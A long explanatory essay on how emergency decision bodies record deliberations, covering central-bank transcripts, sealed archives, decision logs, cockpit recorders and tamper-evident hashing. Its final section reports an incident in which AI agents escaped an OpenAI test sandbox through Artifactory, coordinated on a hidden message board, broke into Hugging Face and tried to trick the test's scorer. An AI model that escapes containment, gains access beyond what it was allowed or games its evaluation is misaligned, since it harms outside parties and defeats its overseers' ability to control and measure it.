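The MPC met over two days. On the first day, members tested explanations of the economic data, asked each other questions and seemed open to other views. On the second, they took turns explaining how they would vote, sometimes with selective evidence. Warsh described the difference using the management researchers David Garvin and Michael Roberto's distinction between *inquiry*, in which a group looks for an answer, and *advocacy*, in which people defend answers they already have.

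He thought publishing the second day's discussion after a delay would do little harm, because members had nearly finished deliberating by that day. It would hold them to account for their votes and might make them prepare better. Publishing the first day's discussion could make members less frank when they were most likely to learn from each other. He therefore recommended releasing transcripts of the second day, along with the main staff briefings, after five to ten years, and not recording the first day at all. The published minutes would cover the first day in more detail, including which explanations members had considered and how much weight they gave each.

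Warsh suggested considering the length of economic cycles and of members' terms when choosing the delay. The Independent reported that the Bank chose eight years, with the first transcripts due in March 2023. The MPC's outside members can serve at most two three-year terms, so any who spoke at a meeting will have left by the time its transcript opens. The Bank began applying the policy in March 2015, according to the LSE, whose researcher Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey supplied some of the evidence for it.

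The recordings Warsh heard complicate the case for turning the recorder off. They captured a first-day discussion that he admired, so taping had evidently not prevented it. But members had presumably expected staff to erase the tapes, and after the hearing in Parliament no future member could be sure of that. Sealing the first day's recording for twenty or thirty years would have been a middle course. In the engineer's example, a twenty-year seal reduces the expected loss from speaking from 7.2 to 0.9. Future members would still have had to trust Parliament to keep the seal in place.

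Warsh's design suits a committee that deliberates on Wednesday and votes on Thursday, but the people on the shutdown call have to do both within an hour. The engineer would probably say "one in three" in the unrecorded part of the call, and an inquiry would learn of that estimate only if the minutes included it.

Warsh also declined to extend his design to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which tries to prevent financial crises and so has more in common with an emergency body. Its members worry about disasters that will probably never happen, especially if they do their job well, so a reader of the transcripts might think them alarmist. Their discussions are also full of confidential information about particular banks. He recommended reconsidering the question in three to five years.

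### The Federal Reserve in 2026

Warsh, who became chairman of the Fed in May 2026, said in a 2023 interview that the Fed should tape only a final round in which members explain their votes, according to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026). He wanted members to argue harder and thought they hedged on tape to avoid looking wrong in hindsight.

Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, told Reuters that the transcripts had impeded discussion "to some extent" but had also led members to prepare more. He said recent chairs had also made meetings less spontaneous by hearing members' views beforehand. If he is right, ending the recordings might not bring back the debate Warsh wants. The political scientist Sarah Binder warned that people would become suspicious about how the Fed reached its decisions.

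By the end of October 2026, the Fed had announced no change to its policy on releasing transcripts. In July, its website still gave a delay of about five years. That month the Fed also named the leaders of a task force on its communications, including former Bank of England governor Mervyn King (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). In *Talk less, smile more*, American Banker expected the task force to suggest reforms at the end of the year.

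On October 28 Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027, and two in 2028, would deal only with long-term strategy. These meetings would resemble the first day of the MPC's meetings because members would not vote on interest rates. When reporters asked what the Fed would disclose about them, he said "it's not obvious", according to The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go* (2026).

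There is also pressure to shorten the delay. Koroes (2026), in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, reported on October 30 that Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wanted the Fed to publish its transcripts and staff forecasts sooner. A member speaking at a meeting that autumn could not be sure that the five-year rule would still apply when the transcript was due for release.

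### Seals that broke early

Boston College's Belfast Project was an oral history of the conflict in Northern Ireland. From 2001 its interviewers recorded former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and of loyalist armed groups. The project promised interviewees that nobody else would hear their tapes until they died or gave permission. The contract with the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, limited this promise to what American law allowed, but the form interviewees signed did not mention the limit.

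In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two participants who had died, which drew attention to the archive. British authorities investigating the IRA's 1972 murder of Jean McConville, a mother of ten, asked the United States for help under a treaty, and in 2011 American prosecutors subpoenaed the tapes. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the researchers' promise gave them no right to keep evidence from a criminal investigation. The next year it reduced the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11, because most had nothing to do with the murder.

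Delay could not protect these speakers well, because murder can be prosecuted at any time and a confession stays almost as harmful for as long as the speaker lives. Sealing each tape until its speaker died also created a problem, because the first tapes to be opened revealed that others existed and contained the names of people who were still alive. A single opening date for the whole archive would have avoided this, though it would not have stopped a subpoena.

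The project also shows that secrecy does not guarantee accuracy. Prosecutors used tapes they attributed to Ivor Bell, a former IRA member, in a case against him connected with the murder. In 2019 a Belfast judge refused to let the jury hear the tapes, and Bell was cleared. The judge reasoned in part that a person who expects nobody to hear him in his lifetime is free to lie, exaggerate and blame others as well as to tell the truth.

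In Japan, an official inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear disaster questioned the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, for about 28 hours in 2011. He later asked the government in writing not to publish the transcript. He said he might have mixed up some events, and he worried that readers would take his whole account as fact. He died in July 2013.

In May 2014 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* obtained the transcript and reported that about 650 workers had defied Yoshida's orders by withdrawing to another nuclear plant. But Yoshida also said in the transcript that he had meant them to wait somewhere safe near the reactors, that his instruction had been passed on imperfectly, and that going to the other plant had been right. Other newspapers then obtained the transcript and disputed the report. In September the government published the whole transcript, explaining that partial quotation had caused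 the misunderstanding Yoshida had feared. The *Asahi* retracted its article the same day.

Publishing the full text was probably the best response to the leak, because readers could check the accusation. But if a government always responds this way, anyone with access to a sealed record can get all of it published by leaking a misleading page. It would be safer to let an independent reviewer publish only the passages needed to correct the leak.

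### Seals that stayed closed too long

The President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992 created an independent review board and required the government to release every record in full within 25 years, by October 26, 2017. A President could postpone a release only by certifying that it would cause identifiable harm, for example to intelligence operations or foreign relations, and that the harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure.

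The deadline slipped repeatedly:

- In October 2017 President Trump released some records and gave agencies another six months to review the rest.
- In April 2018 he postponed many of the remaining releases until October 2021.
- In October 2021 President Biden postponed them until December 2022, partly because the pandemic had slowed the review.
- In December 2022 he released thousands of documents but allowed agencies until mid-2023 to review others.
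- In June 2023 he left the remaining redactions to agency plans that tied release to particular events, with no single final date.

After returning to office, Trump ordered the release of the Kennedy assassination records, and the National Archives published a large batch in March 2025, more than 61 years after the assassination. The release was hasty, and some pages contained the Social Security numbers of living people.

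Under the law, about 88 percent of the records were fully open before the 2017 deadline and most of the rest were partly open, so the postponements affected a small and unusually sensitive share. But agencies always had a reason to ask for more time, and a President risked less by agreeing than by releasing a record that might cause harm.

Opening an archive later than promised gives advisers more protection than they expected, so it does not make them less candid. The delay harms everyone who accepted secrecy in exchange for a fixed opening date. It also gives opponents of sealing a good reason to demand immediate access next time. A better rule would keep each extension short, require a published reason for each document, and give the decision to somebody outside the agency that created the document.

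### Laws and split custody

A statute can protect sealed records better than an archivist's promise can. In 1999, Britain and Ireland created a commission to find the bodies of people whom armed groups had killed and secretly buried during the Northern Ireland conflict, which is also the subject of the Belfast tapes. The laws that set up the commission bar prosecutors from using information given to it as evidence against anyone. Informants came forward, and their information led searchers to several of the bodies.

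This protection works partly because it is narrow. Police can still investigate the killings using other evidence. A law for emergency bodies could similarly prevent lawyers from using a sealed remark in a civil suit, while leaving an inquiry free to read it. But a statute can't stop a leak, control what a foreign court does with a copy, or prevent a later legislature from changing the rules.

Another remedy is to split custody so that nobody can open the archive alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key into pieces so that, for example, any three of five holders can reconstruct it but two learn nothing about it. The holders could be a court, a national archive, a university, an auditor and a former judge. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of improperly giving up its piece during the eight years, the chance that at least three do so is about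 0.9 percent. The chance of losing the record forever is the same if each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its piece.

The five holders' decisions may not be independent, though, because one court order or new law could apply to all of them at once. Spreading the holders across several countries would make a legitimate inquiry harder. Split custody also can't protect a copy on a participant's phone or stop the secretary from describing the meeting to a reporter.

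### Reviewers who read the record at once

The most useful remedy for an emergency body is probably to let a few cleared reviewers read the record immediately while keeping it closed to everyone else. They could look for illegality, correct mistakes and tell an inquiry which parts it needs. If the group had ignored a good warning, the public would not have to wait eight years for someone independent to notice.

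In the engineer's example, an eight-year seal leaves her better off by 1.9 if she speaks. She will therefore still speak if she expects the reviewers to do her less harm than that, perhaps by criticizing her privately. If they can end her career, the seal gives her little protection.

Advisers who know the reviewers' opinions may also shift what they say toward those opinions, as people did in the psychology experiments on accountability. The group being reviewed should not choose its own reviewers. South Korea faced a similar conflict of interest when control of sealed records passed to an acting president who was himself under suspicion. Reviewers can report that a decision was reasonable, but they can't give voters the evidence, so the public has to take their word for it until the record opens.

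### Time-lock encryption

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a way to seal a record without a trusted custodian in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996). The method encrypts the record and hides the key behind a calculation that takes a known number of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers working together finish hardly any faster than one.

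The calculation is repeated squaring. A small example starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by 253 each time. Ten rounds give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71. Someone who knows that 253 is 11 × 23 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and this person can replace 1,024 with 144, its remainder after division by 220 (10 × 22). Raising 2 to the power 144 also gives a remainder of 71. The saving is small here, but a real puzzle uses a number too large for anyone else to factor and perhaps trillions of squarings. Its creator can find the answer in moments, use it to hide the key, and destroy the two factors, while everyone else has to do all the squarings.

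The weakness of time-lock puzzles is that nobody can predict how fast computers will become. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of nearly 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years, and a team using specialized hardware was close to finishing after about two months. A puzzle also opens only if someone keeps a computer working on it.

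Newer services let a file be opened at a set time rather than after a long calculation. One of them, tlock, relies on drand, a network run by a group of companies, universities and other organizations. The network publishes a new digital signature every few seconds, and a user can encrypt a file so that only the signature due at a chosen future time will unlock it. More than half of the network's members must take part in producing that signature, so no single organization can open the file early. But enough members could open it early if they colluded, and if the network shut down before the chosen time, the file might never open.

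Both methods shut out official inquiries as well as newspapers. If the only recording of the shutdown call is locked for eight years, an investigator can't hear it after eight weeks, however good her reasons. If the group keeps a second copy for her, a court can order the group to hand it over, so the time lock adds little protection. Time-lock encryption is better suited to ensuring that the record is eventually released. The group could give a cleared reviewer a readable copy and publish an encrypted one that will open on the promised date, even if a later government objects. But nobody could then postpone the release, even to remove the name of an informant whose life was in danger.

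## Decision logs written during the emergency

A decision log protects advisers by leaving out most of what they say. The next team can read it the same night, unlike a sealed archive, which protects advisers by making readers wait.

### What goes into an entry

On the shutdown call, the most important entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:22 (written at 14:24) |
| Decision | Cut power to both cities |
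| Who decided, and on what authority | The chair, under the grid operator's emergency powers |
| Information available | Alarm since 14:05; engineering estimate at 14:10, one in three that alarm is false |
| Options rejected | Wait 20 minutes for a second sensor check; cut power to one city only |
| Dissent | Legal adviser doubts that the group has the authority |
| Review | 15:00, or sooner if the sensor check arrives |

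British emergency services use a similar form, the *Joint Decision Log* (2016), published by JESIP, the program that trains police, fire and ambulance services to work together. Commanders use it to record what they know, what could go wrong, which policies they considered, what options they have, and why they chose one. It has spaces for the time and result of a later review, and for the names of the people deciding and the person writing. It also includes a question about whether the commanders share a common position, but none of its six numbered steps includes a question about who disagreed.

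An emergency body should add that question, then decide whether to attach a name to the answer. The lawyer probably wants her name recorded for her own defense, while the engineer may not want hers beside a doubt that could prove wrong. The group could let each dissenter choose before the secretary closes the entry. In a group of eight, though, leaving out the name gives a specialist little protection, since everyone will guess who raised a legal doubt.

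The group talked for twelve minutes between the engineer's estimate and the order, but the log entry contains only the result. A reader can't tell whether the chair announced a preference before anyone else spoke, whether three people gave in at the end, or whether a good question went unanswered. Malin's notes on Soviet Presidium meetings had the same defect.

For the same reason, people should be less guarded when a secretary keeps a log than when the meeting is recorded. Nobody will quote the engineer's clumsy first estimate if the secretary writes down only the final one. This is a reasonable inference, but neither the laboratory experiments nor the Federal Reserve studies tested a log of this kind.

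### Log-keepers beside the commander

A chair can't write good log entries while deciding whether to black out two cities, so British emergency services give commanders a trained log-keeper, or loggist. NHS England's (2022) standards for emergency staff list recording decisions as a separate skill with its own performance criteria. EPC Resilience, which trains loggists, says they work closely with decision-makers to record information, decisions and reasons accurately.

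The rules for writing entries are mostly meant to prevent later changes and excuses. JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* says commanders should keep the log electronically or in ink, make each entry at the first reasonable opportunity, and explain any delay of more than a few minutes. By comparison, Japan's historic-emergency rules normally allow three months for records that ministries write afterwards.

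In September 2026 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published *Record keeping*, new guidance that asks for a trail covering "both activity and inactivity". Inactivity belongs in the record because waiting can also be a decision. If the group on the shutdown call puts off its choice for twenty minutes and a transformer burns out, an inquiry needs to know whether the members chose to wait or never got round to deciding.

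Under the police guidance, each level of command should also keep its own log, which lets an investigator compare them. If the chair's log records an order at 14:22 and the control room's log records its arrival at 14:31, the comparison reveals a nine-minute delay that neither log would show alone.

The guidance gives several reasons for keeping logs, including handovers, debriefing and inquiries. Gloucestershire County Council also tells staff, in the log book it gives them, that the entries will be their evidence when they have to justify their own actions. It warns them that they remain responsible for the log even when a loggist is writing it.

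A commander who thinks of the log as her future defense may dictate entries that make the discussion sound better than it was, and a junior loggist may not feel able to object. Writing entries within minutes limits this problem, because the commander doesn't yet know which version of events will make her look good.

The log book opens with the motto that if something isn't written down, it didn't happen. The inquiry into the September 11 attacks found that this is a bad rule for an investigator, though it may be useful advice for a tired commander.

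### Who authorized the shootdown on September 11

On the morning of September 11, 2001, after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, Vice President Dick Cheney ordered the military to shoot down any further hijacked planes. He was in a shelter under the White House, and President George W. Bush was aboard Air Force One. The order raised a legal question because the Vice President is not in the military chain of command, which runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense (Graff, 2019, *Behind the 9/11 White House Order to Shoot Down U.S. Airliners*). Cheney therefore needed Bush's approval.

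Bush and Cheney both told investigators that they had spoken by phone soon after Cheney reached the shelter's conference room, and that Bush had authorized the military to fire. According to notes of their interview, which Good Morning America quoted after the notes were released, Bush gave the approval before 10:00, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, heard Cheney's side of the call.

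Philip Zelikow, who had earlier edited the Kennedy transcripts, told the 9/11 Commission that its staff had found no log of the call. Cheney's wife, Lynne, and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, were taking notes near him, but neither recorded the call, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*.

The surviving records settled several other points. Cheney gave the order sometime between 10:12 and 10:18, according to the staff report quoted in American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order*. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, then suggested that Cheney call the President to confirm it, and there is documentary evidence that he did. Bolten said he had not heard Cheney discuss it with Bush earlier. The Commission also established that the order reached pilots only after the last hijacked plane had crashed, as Fox News reported. The missing entry therefore made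 no difference to anyone aboard the planes, but it left open whether Cheney had at first acted on his own.

The missing notes are evidence against the earlier call, and their weight depends on how reliably the note-takers recorded calls. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the testimony alone makes the call as likely as not, and that each of the two note-takers would independently have written it down half the time. If the call took place, both would have missed it one time in four, so finding nothing in either set of notes lowers its probability from 50 to 20 percent. If instead a trained log-keeper who records 95 percent of calls had been in the room and had written nothing, the probability would fall from 50 to about 5 percent. An investigator can draw conclusions from a gap in a record only if she knows how complete the record normally is. This is a good argument for having a loggist,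 which the British guidance doesn't include.

Interviews could not fill the gap. Bush and Cheney agreed to meet the Commission only together, according to Florida Bulldog (2022), so investigators could not compare two independent accounts. An anonymous commissioner later told Vanity Fair (2004) that the members "purposely did not reach a conclusion" to avoid accusing the two men of lying.

A log entry giving the time of the call, the two speakers' names and the words "President authorizes" would have settled most of this. The field for authority would have needed careful wording, though. A declassified memo at the National Archives sets out a chronology from military logs and transcripts, and its author thought that one reading of the rules gave somebody below the President and the Defense Secretary the authority to fire. Investigators would want to know which rule the people in the shelter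 thought they were using, as well as who had spoken to whom.

### What pilots accept in return for being recorded

An emergency body would not have to choose what to log if it could record everything without making anyone more guarded. Airline pilots work under an arrangement meant to achieve this.

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required cockpit voice recorders since the 1960s. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a microphone, usually above and between the two pilots, picks up their conversation, engine noise, warnings and the clicks of switches. The recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power and records over the oldest sound when its memory is full.

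Pilots accept this partly because the law restricts what others can do with the recording:

- *International rules.* The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, tells countries not to use cockpit recordings for anything except accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Countries must also keep the audio from the public.
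- *Release in the United States.* The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not punish anyone, may not publish the audio. It must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident.
- *Lawsuits.* A judge can give the parties more than the published transcript only if they need it for a fair trial, and must then restrict who sees it.
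- *Punishment.* The FAA may not use a recording to fine a pilot or take away a license. In 2024 Congress also barred employers from using recordings to discipline flight crew.

The 2024 provision was part of a bargain over longer recordings. American cockpit voice recorders had to keep only the last two hours, and the NTSB kept losing evidence. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to about 100 feet and flew over two aircraft waiting there. By the time the airline realized how serious this was, the recorder had erased the approach, so investigators never heard what the pilots said or how tired they sounded.

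In 2018 the NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which cockpit voice recordings had been overwritten, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. It asked for recorders that hold 25 hours of audio, which ICAO and European regulators already required on large new aircraft built after January 1, 2021.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, objected that longer recordings would intrude further on crews' privacy and make leaks and misuse more likely. The objection has some merit, because a two-hour recording covers little more than the flight that went wrong, while a 25-hour recording could cover eight three-hour flights, including the private conversations of crews who had nothing to do with the accident.

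Cost was a minor issue. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour cockpit voice recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one, or $69.7 million over 20 years for all affected new aircraft. Its final rule of February 2, 2026, applies to newly built aircraft, with later deadlines for some smaller ones. The 2024 law also requires airlines to refit existing aircraft within six years, according to PolicyRisk's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

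Cockpit voice recorders don't stop pilots from talking. In 1988, while waiting to take off from Dallas, the crew of Delta Flight 1141 joked about what the press would hear on their tape if they crashed, and they crashed on takeoff soon afterwards. One crew's jokes can't show whether other pilots keep professional doubts to themselves. But a cockpit is an unusually good place for frankness, because a captain who ignores a sound warning may die with the first officer who gave it.

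### Which parts an emergency body could copy

An emergency body could copy the separation between investigating and punishing. Investigators who can't fine or dismiss anyone would hear the recording first and publish a transcript of the relevant passages, but never the audio. The engineer would then not have to hear her frightened voice on the news, and the inquiry would lose very little.

The ban on punishment is harder to copy because it needs a statute. An employer can promise not to discipline anyone over a recording, but that promise would not stop a prosecutor or someone suing over the blackout. The protection would also suit the engineer much better than the elected minister. The public can give up blaming a pilot in return for safer flights, but it has a stronger claim to know what a minister decided and why, since voters have to judge her. A body that includes both engineers and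 ministers might need different rules for each.

An emergency body can't copy the cockpit recorder's automatic erasure at all. A pilot knows that after nearly every flight the recorder will erase her words without anyone having listened, but an emergency body meets only when something has gone wrong, so somebody will probably want every recording it makes. In the rough formula for expected harm, *s* × *a* × *h*, the pilot benefits from a very low *s*, while the engineer has to rely on legal limits that reduce *a* and *h*.

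A crash also triggers an investigation automatically. An emergency body would have to define its own trigger in advance, such as any order that cuts power to more than 100,000 people. Otherwise the members who made the decision could decide whether anyone may listen to the recording.

### How to make a changed entry show

Someone can alter a written log. Ink makes this harder on paper, and a tamper-evident log does the same for a computer file. It uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a second text with the same hash.

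The log works like this:

1. The secretary writes the first entry, and the computer calculates its hash.
2. The secretary writes the second entry. The computer adds the first hash to it and calculates a hash of the two together.
3. Each later entry includes the hash of the one before, so the latest hash depends on every entry so far.
4. The computer sends each new hash to somebody outside the group, such as a court or an archive, who notes when it arrived.

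A simplified example shows why this works. Instead of using a real hash, we can write the time of the entry as a number, add ten times the previous fingerprint, divide the sum by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose that after the emergency someone changes the time of the order from 14:22 to 14:12 to make the group look faster.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 Alarm received | 1405 → **47** | 1405 → **47** |
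| 14:10 Engineer estimates one in three that alarm is false | 1410 + 470 = 1880 → **37** | 1410 + 470 = 1880 → **37** |
| 14:22 Chair orders shutdown | 1422 + 370 = 1792 → **46** | 1412 + 370 = 1782 → **36** |
| 14:40 Operators confirm that both cities are off | 1440 + 460 = 1900 → **57** | 1440 + 360 = 1800 → **54** |

Nobody edited the last entry, but its fingerprint has changed from 57 to 54. The court has 57 on file, so it knows the log has changed. If it also has the earlier fingerprints, it can trace the first mismatch to the third entry. It can't recover that entry's original wording from the fingerprints, so the group still needs a backup copy.

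Without the outside copy, the forger could recalculate every fingerprint after the change and leave a log that looks intact. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed linking records in this way in 1991, later founded a company that printed its latest fingerprint in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*, where a forger could not have changed it without altering every copy of the newspaper.

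The court learns almost nothing from a hash, so lodging one adds little to the risk that an adviser's words will leak. But an outsider who knew the rest of an entry could work out the missing odds by calculating hashes for "one in two", "one in three" and so on until one matched. To prevent this, the computer needs to add a long random number to each entry before calculating its hash.

In a chained log, the secretary corrects an honest mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the original in place. The new entry gives the old time, the new time, the reason for the correction and the name of the person making it.

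The chain can't detect a remark that nobody wrote down or an entry that was false when written. If the secretary writes "14:12" at 14:22, every later hash will be consistent with the false time. The court's record of when each hash arrived limits this kind of cheating. It can show that the log contained an entry by a certain minute, and a ten-minute gap between the stated time and the hash's arrival would need explaining. But the court can't tell whether the chair gave the order at the stated time.

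### The Israeli call record

A dispute about the morning of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, shows the value of an original record and the limits of protecting one. According to The Times of Israel's *Reported transcript quotes Netanyahu’s chief of staff*, Avi Gil, then Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's military secretary, has said that he woke Netanyahu with a WhatsApp call at 6:29 a.m. and called again on a secure line at 6:40. The computer record of the second call runs from 6:40 to 6:44.

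Police investigated whether Tzachi Braverman, Netanyahu's chief of staff, had in January 2024 falsified the record of the secure call. According to Ynet's *Netanyahu's Oct. 7 records probe*, he allegedly told a stenographer to change the call's time from 6:40 to 6:29, and allegedly made the change himself when she refused. The Times of Israel reported that she told him she couldn't alter the computerized time, and that he then changed it by hand.

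The eleven-minute change could matter because the two calls were reportedly very different. Arab 48's *ماذا أراد برافيرمان من تغيير توقيت مكالمة نتنياهو صباح 7 أكتوبر؟* (2026), citing Israel's public broadcaster, reported that Netanyahu sounded surprised in the first call, which nobody officially recorded, and gave operational orders in the second. Law-enforcement officials reportedly think the new time could have made it look as though there had been only one call, in which he took charge from the first minute.

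Braverman denies wrongdoing. The Jerusalem Post's *Braverman case awaits prosecution decision as Gadi Eisenkot presses AG* reports that he confirmed to police that he had changed the time, but his lawyer says he was correcting an error and had the authority to do so. Braverman says he knew there had been a call at 6:29 and thought the record referred to that call. Netanyahu's party, Likud, called the accusations "a false blood libel". Eisenkot, an opposition leader, has alleged that Netanyahu was involved, but investigators have made no such finding.

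Police believe they have enough evidence to charge Braverman over the call record, but sources told *Haaretz* that a charge was unlikely because prosecutors would struggle to disprove an honest mistake, according to The Times of Israel's *Police said to believe there is enough evidence*. On November 11, 2026, i24NEWS's *Netanyahu's former chief of staff to be indicted* (2026) reported that the attorney general had decided to indict him, but it did not say in which case, and she had not formally announced a decision. Braverman is also suspected of obstructing a separate investigation into the leak of classified documents to the German newspaper *Bild*, and prosecutors reportedly plan to charge him over that, according to The Times of Israel's *Prosecutors reportedly intend to charge PM's chief of staff*. By mid-November, no charge over the call record had been made public.

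A hash chain would have added little here because police have both the original and the altered version, and Braverman agrees that he changed the time. The dispute is about why he changed it. A rule requiring corrections to be new, signed entries would have helped more. Braverman would have had to write down his reason next to the original time in January 2024, and Gil could have seen it and told him that there had been two calls.

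Technical protection for the 6:40 record could not have supplied the missing record of the 6:29 call. Under the British guidance, somebody would have written up the 6:29 call as soon as possible, with a note explaining the delay. Gil has urged any future commission of inquiry to demand the original recordings instead of relying on transcripts. This is good advice for the 6:40 call, but it would not help with the one at 6:29.

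## Records for bodies that decide in AI emergencies

The first people to make decisions in an AI emergency will probably work for a company. On July 19, 2026, for example, staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to respond to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps by running commands and using software tools) that had taken control of some of the company's systems. No public-records law covers what those staff said to each other that day.

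### Which laws reach which bodies

| Body | What it could do in an emergency | Law on its records | How outsiders can get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's leaders and incident responders | Stop a model, cut its network access, warn victims | No general duty to record discussions | Subpoenas and lawsuits |
| A board's safety committee | Question the leaders and demand changes | Company law and the board's own rules | The same, and sometimes requests from shareholders |
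| Britain's crisis committee, COBR | Coordinate the government's response | Public records and freedom-of-information laws | Information requests, inquiries, and the archives after about 20 years |
| The U.S. Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies and advise the President | The Federal Records Act or the PRA, depending on whose papers they are | FOIA requests for agency papers, and the PRA's timetable for the rest |
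| The U.S.–China channel for AI incidents | Pass on warnings | On the American side, the law that covers whoever takes the notes | FOIA or the PRA, though the notes would probably be classified |

Investigators can force a company to hand over the records it has. The California attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Members of Congress have mostly sent letters, which are easier to answer slowly. House members asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by August 24, and it supplied only some of them, on August 31, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Like FOIA in the Kissinger case, a demand for documents can't produce a record that nobody made.

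Shareholders of a company registered in Delaware can ask to inspect its board minutes. If there are none, a court can order the company to produce the nearest equivalent, so a board that keeps no minutes may expose less formal papers instead.

Companies can also close records, with no set date for opening them, by asking lawyers to run an investigation and then claiming legal privilege over what the lawyers and their experts write. OpenAI reported that it hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers after the July incident. This is normal practice, and courts don't always accept privilege claims, but historians can't count on ever reading such papers.

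President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary as members. The force reports to the President and his chief of staff and has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It will also consider how companies and agencies report AI incidents. These tasks are advisory, so the force is not yet an emergency body, but a President could easily turn to it in a crisis.

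If the task force only advises and assists the President, FOIA probably doesn't cover it. In Meyer v. Bush (1993), an appeals court held that a task force of senior officials under President Reagan was not an agency under FOIA, even though its members ran agencies. The task force's own papers would then come under the PRA, while notes that Clayton's staff keep for his office would normally come under the Federal Records Act. The records of the Signal chat were split the same way. The Federal Trade Commission must record its closed meetings, but that duty doesn't apply to task force meetings its chairman attends.

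The channel with China, which the United States announced in September 2026, can't make decisions. But each government would probably keep its own record of a warning sent through it, and the other could not delete that record. Historians know about Robert Kennedy's 1962 assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey partly because the Soviet ambassador reported it to Moscow.

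### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out by exploiting weaknesses in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. From July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

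OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both came out on August 26. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the latter with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside Artifactory, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

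The reports establish far more about the agents than about the people in charge of them:

| Question | The agents | The people |
|---|---|---|
| When did they act? | Often to the minute: a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data at 04:38 UTC on July 11 | Mostly the date |
| Who acted? | Individual agents, by the names they gave themselves | Groups such as "on-call response staff" |
| Why? | Written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts | Almost no reasons |
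| What else did they consider? | Several ways of tricking the scorer, and who worked on each | Not stated |

OpenAI's timeline of key technical events has about 70 entries, and only four clearly describe something its staff did. The timeline omits two of the most important human decisions, which appear briefly elsewhere in the report. On June 27, after a monitoring alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5 the company took Artifactory offline because agents had compromised it, and on July 7 it restarted the cyber tests. The report doesn't say who decided to restart them or whether anyone objected.

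The OpenAI report also says that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet responders had seen the board on June 27, and another internal team had seen agents using it around May 26, six weeks before the tests restarted. As in Denmark's mink cull, the people who had the warning lacked the authority to act on it.

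METR could not fill this gap because its seven agreed questions covered only the agents and the test, not OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but about the agents' behavior and the data. As a result, we know that one agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the staff wrote when they found the board.

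Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called it reckless to continue the tests after detecting such behavior. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reported that METR had not determined when OpenAI learned of the behavior. The published evidence is consistent with his charge, but also with a tired engineer who mistook the activity for ordinary test behavior and did not know the agents could reach the internet. A log entry from June 27 recording the staff's estimate of the danger, the options they rejected and the time of the next review would help show which explanation is correct.

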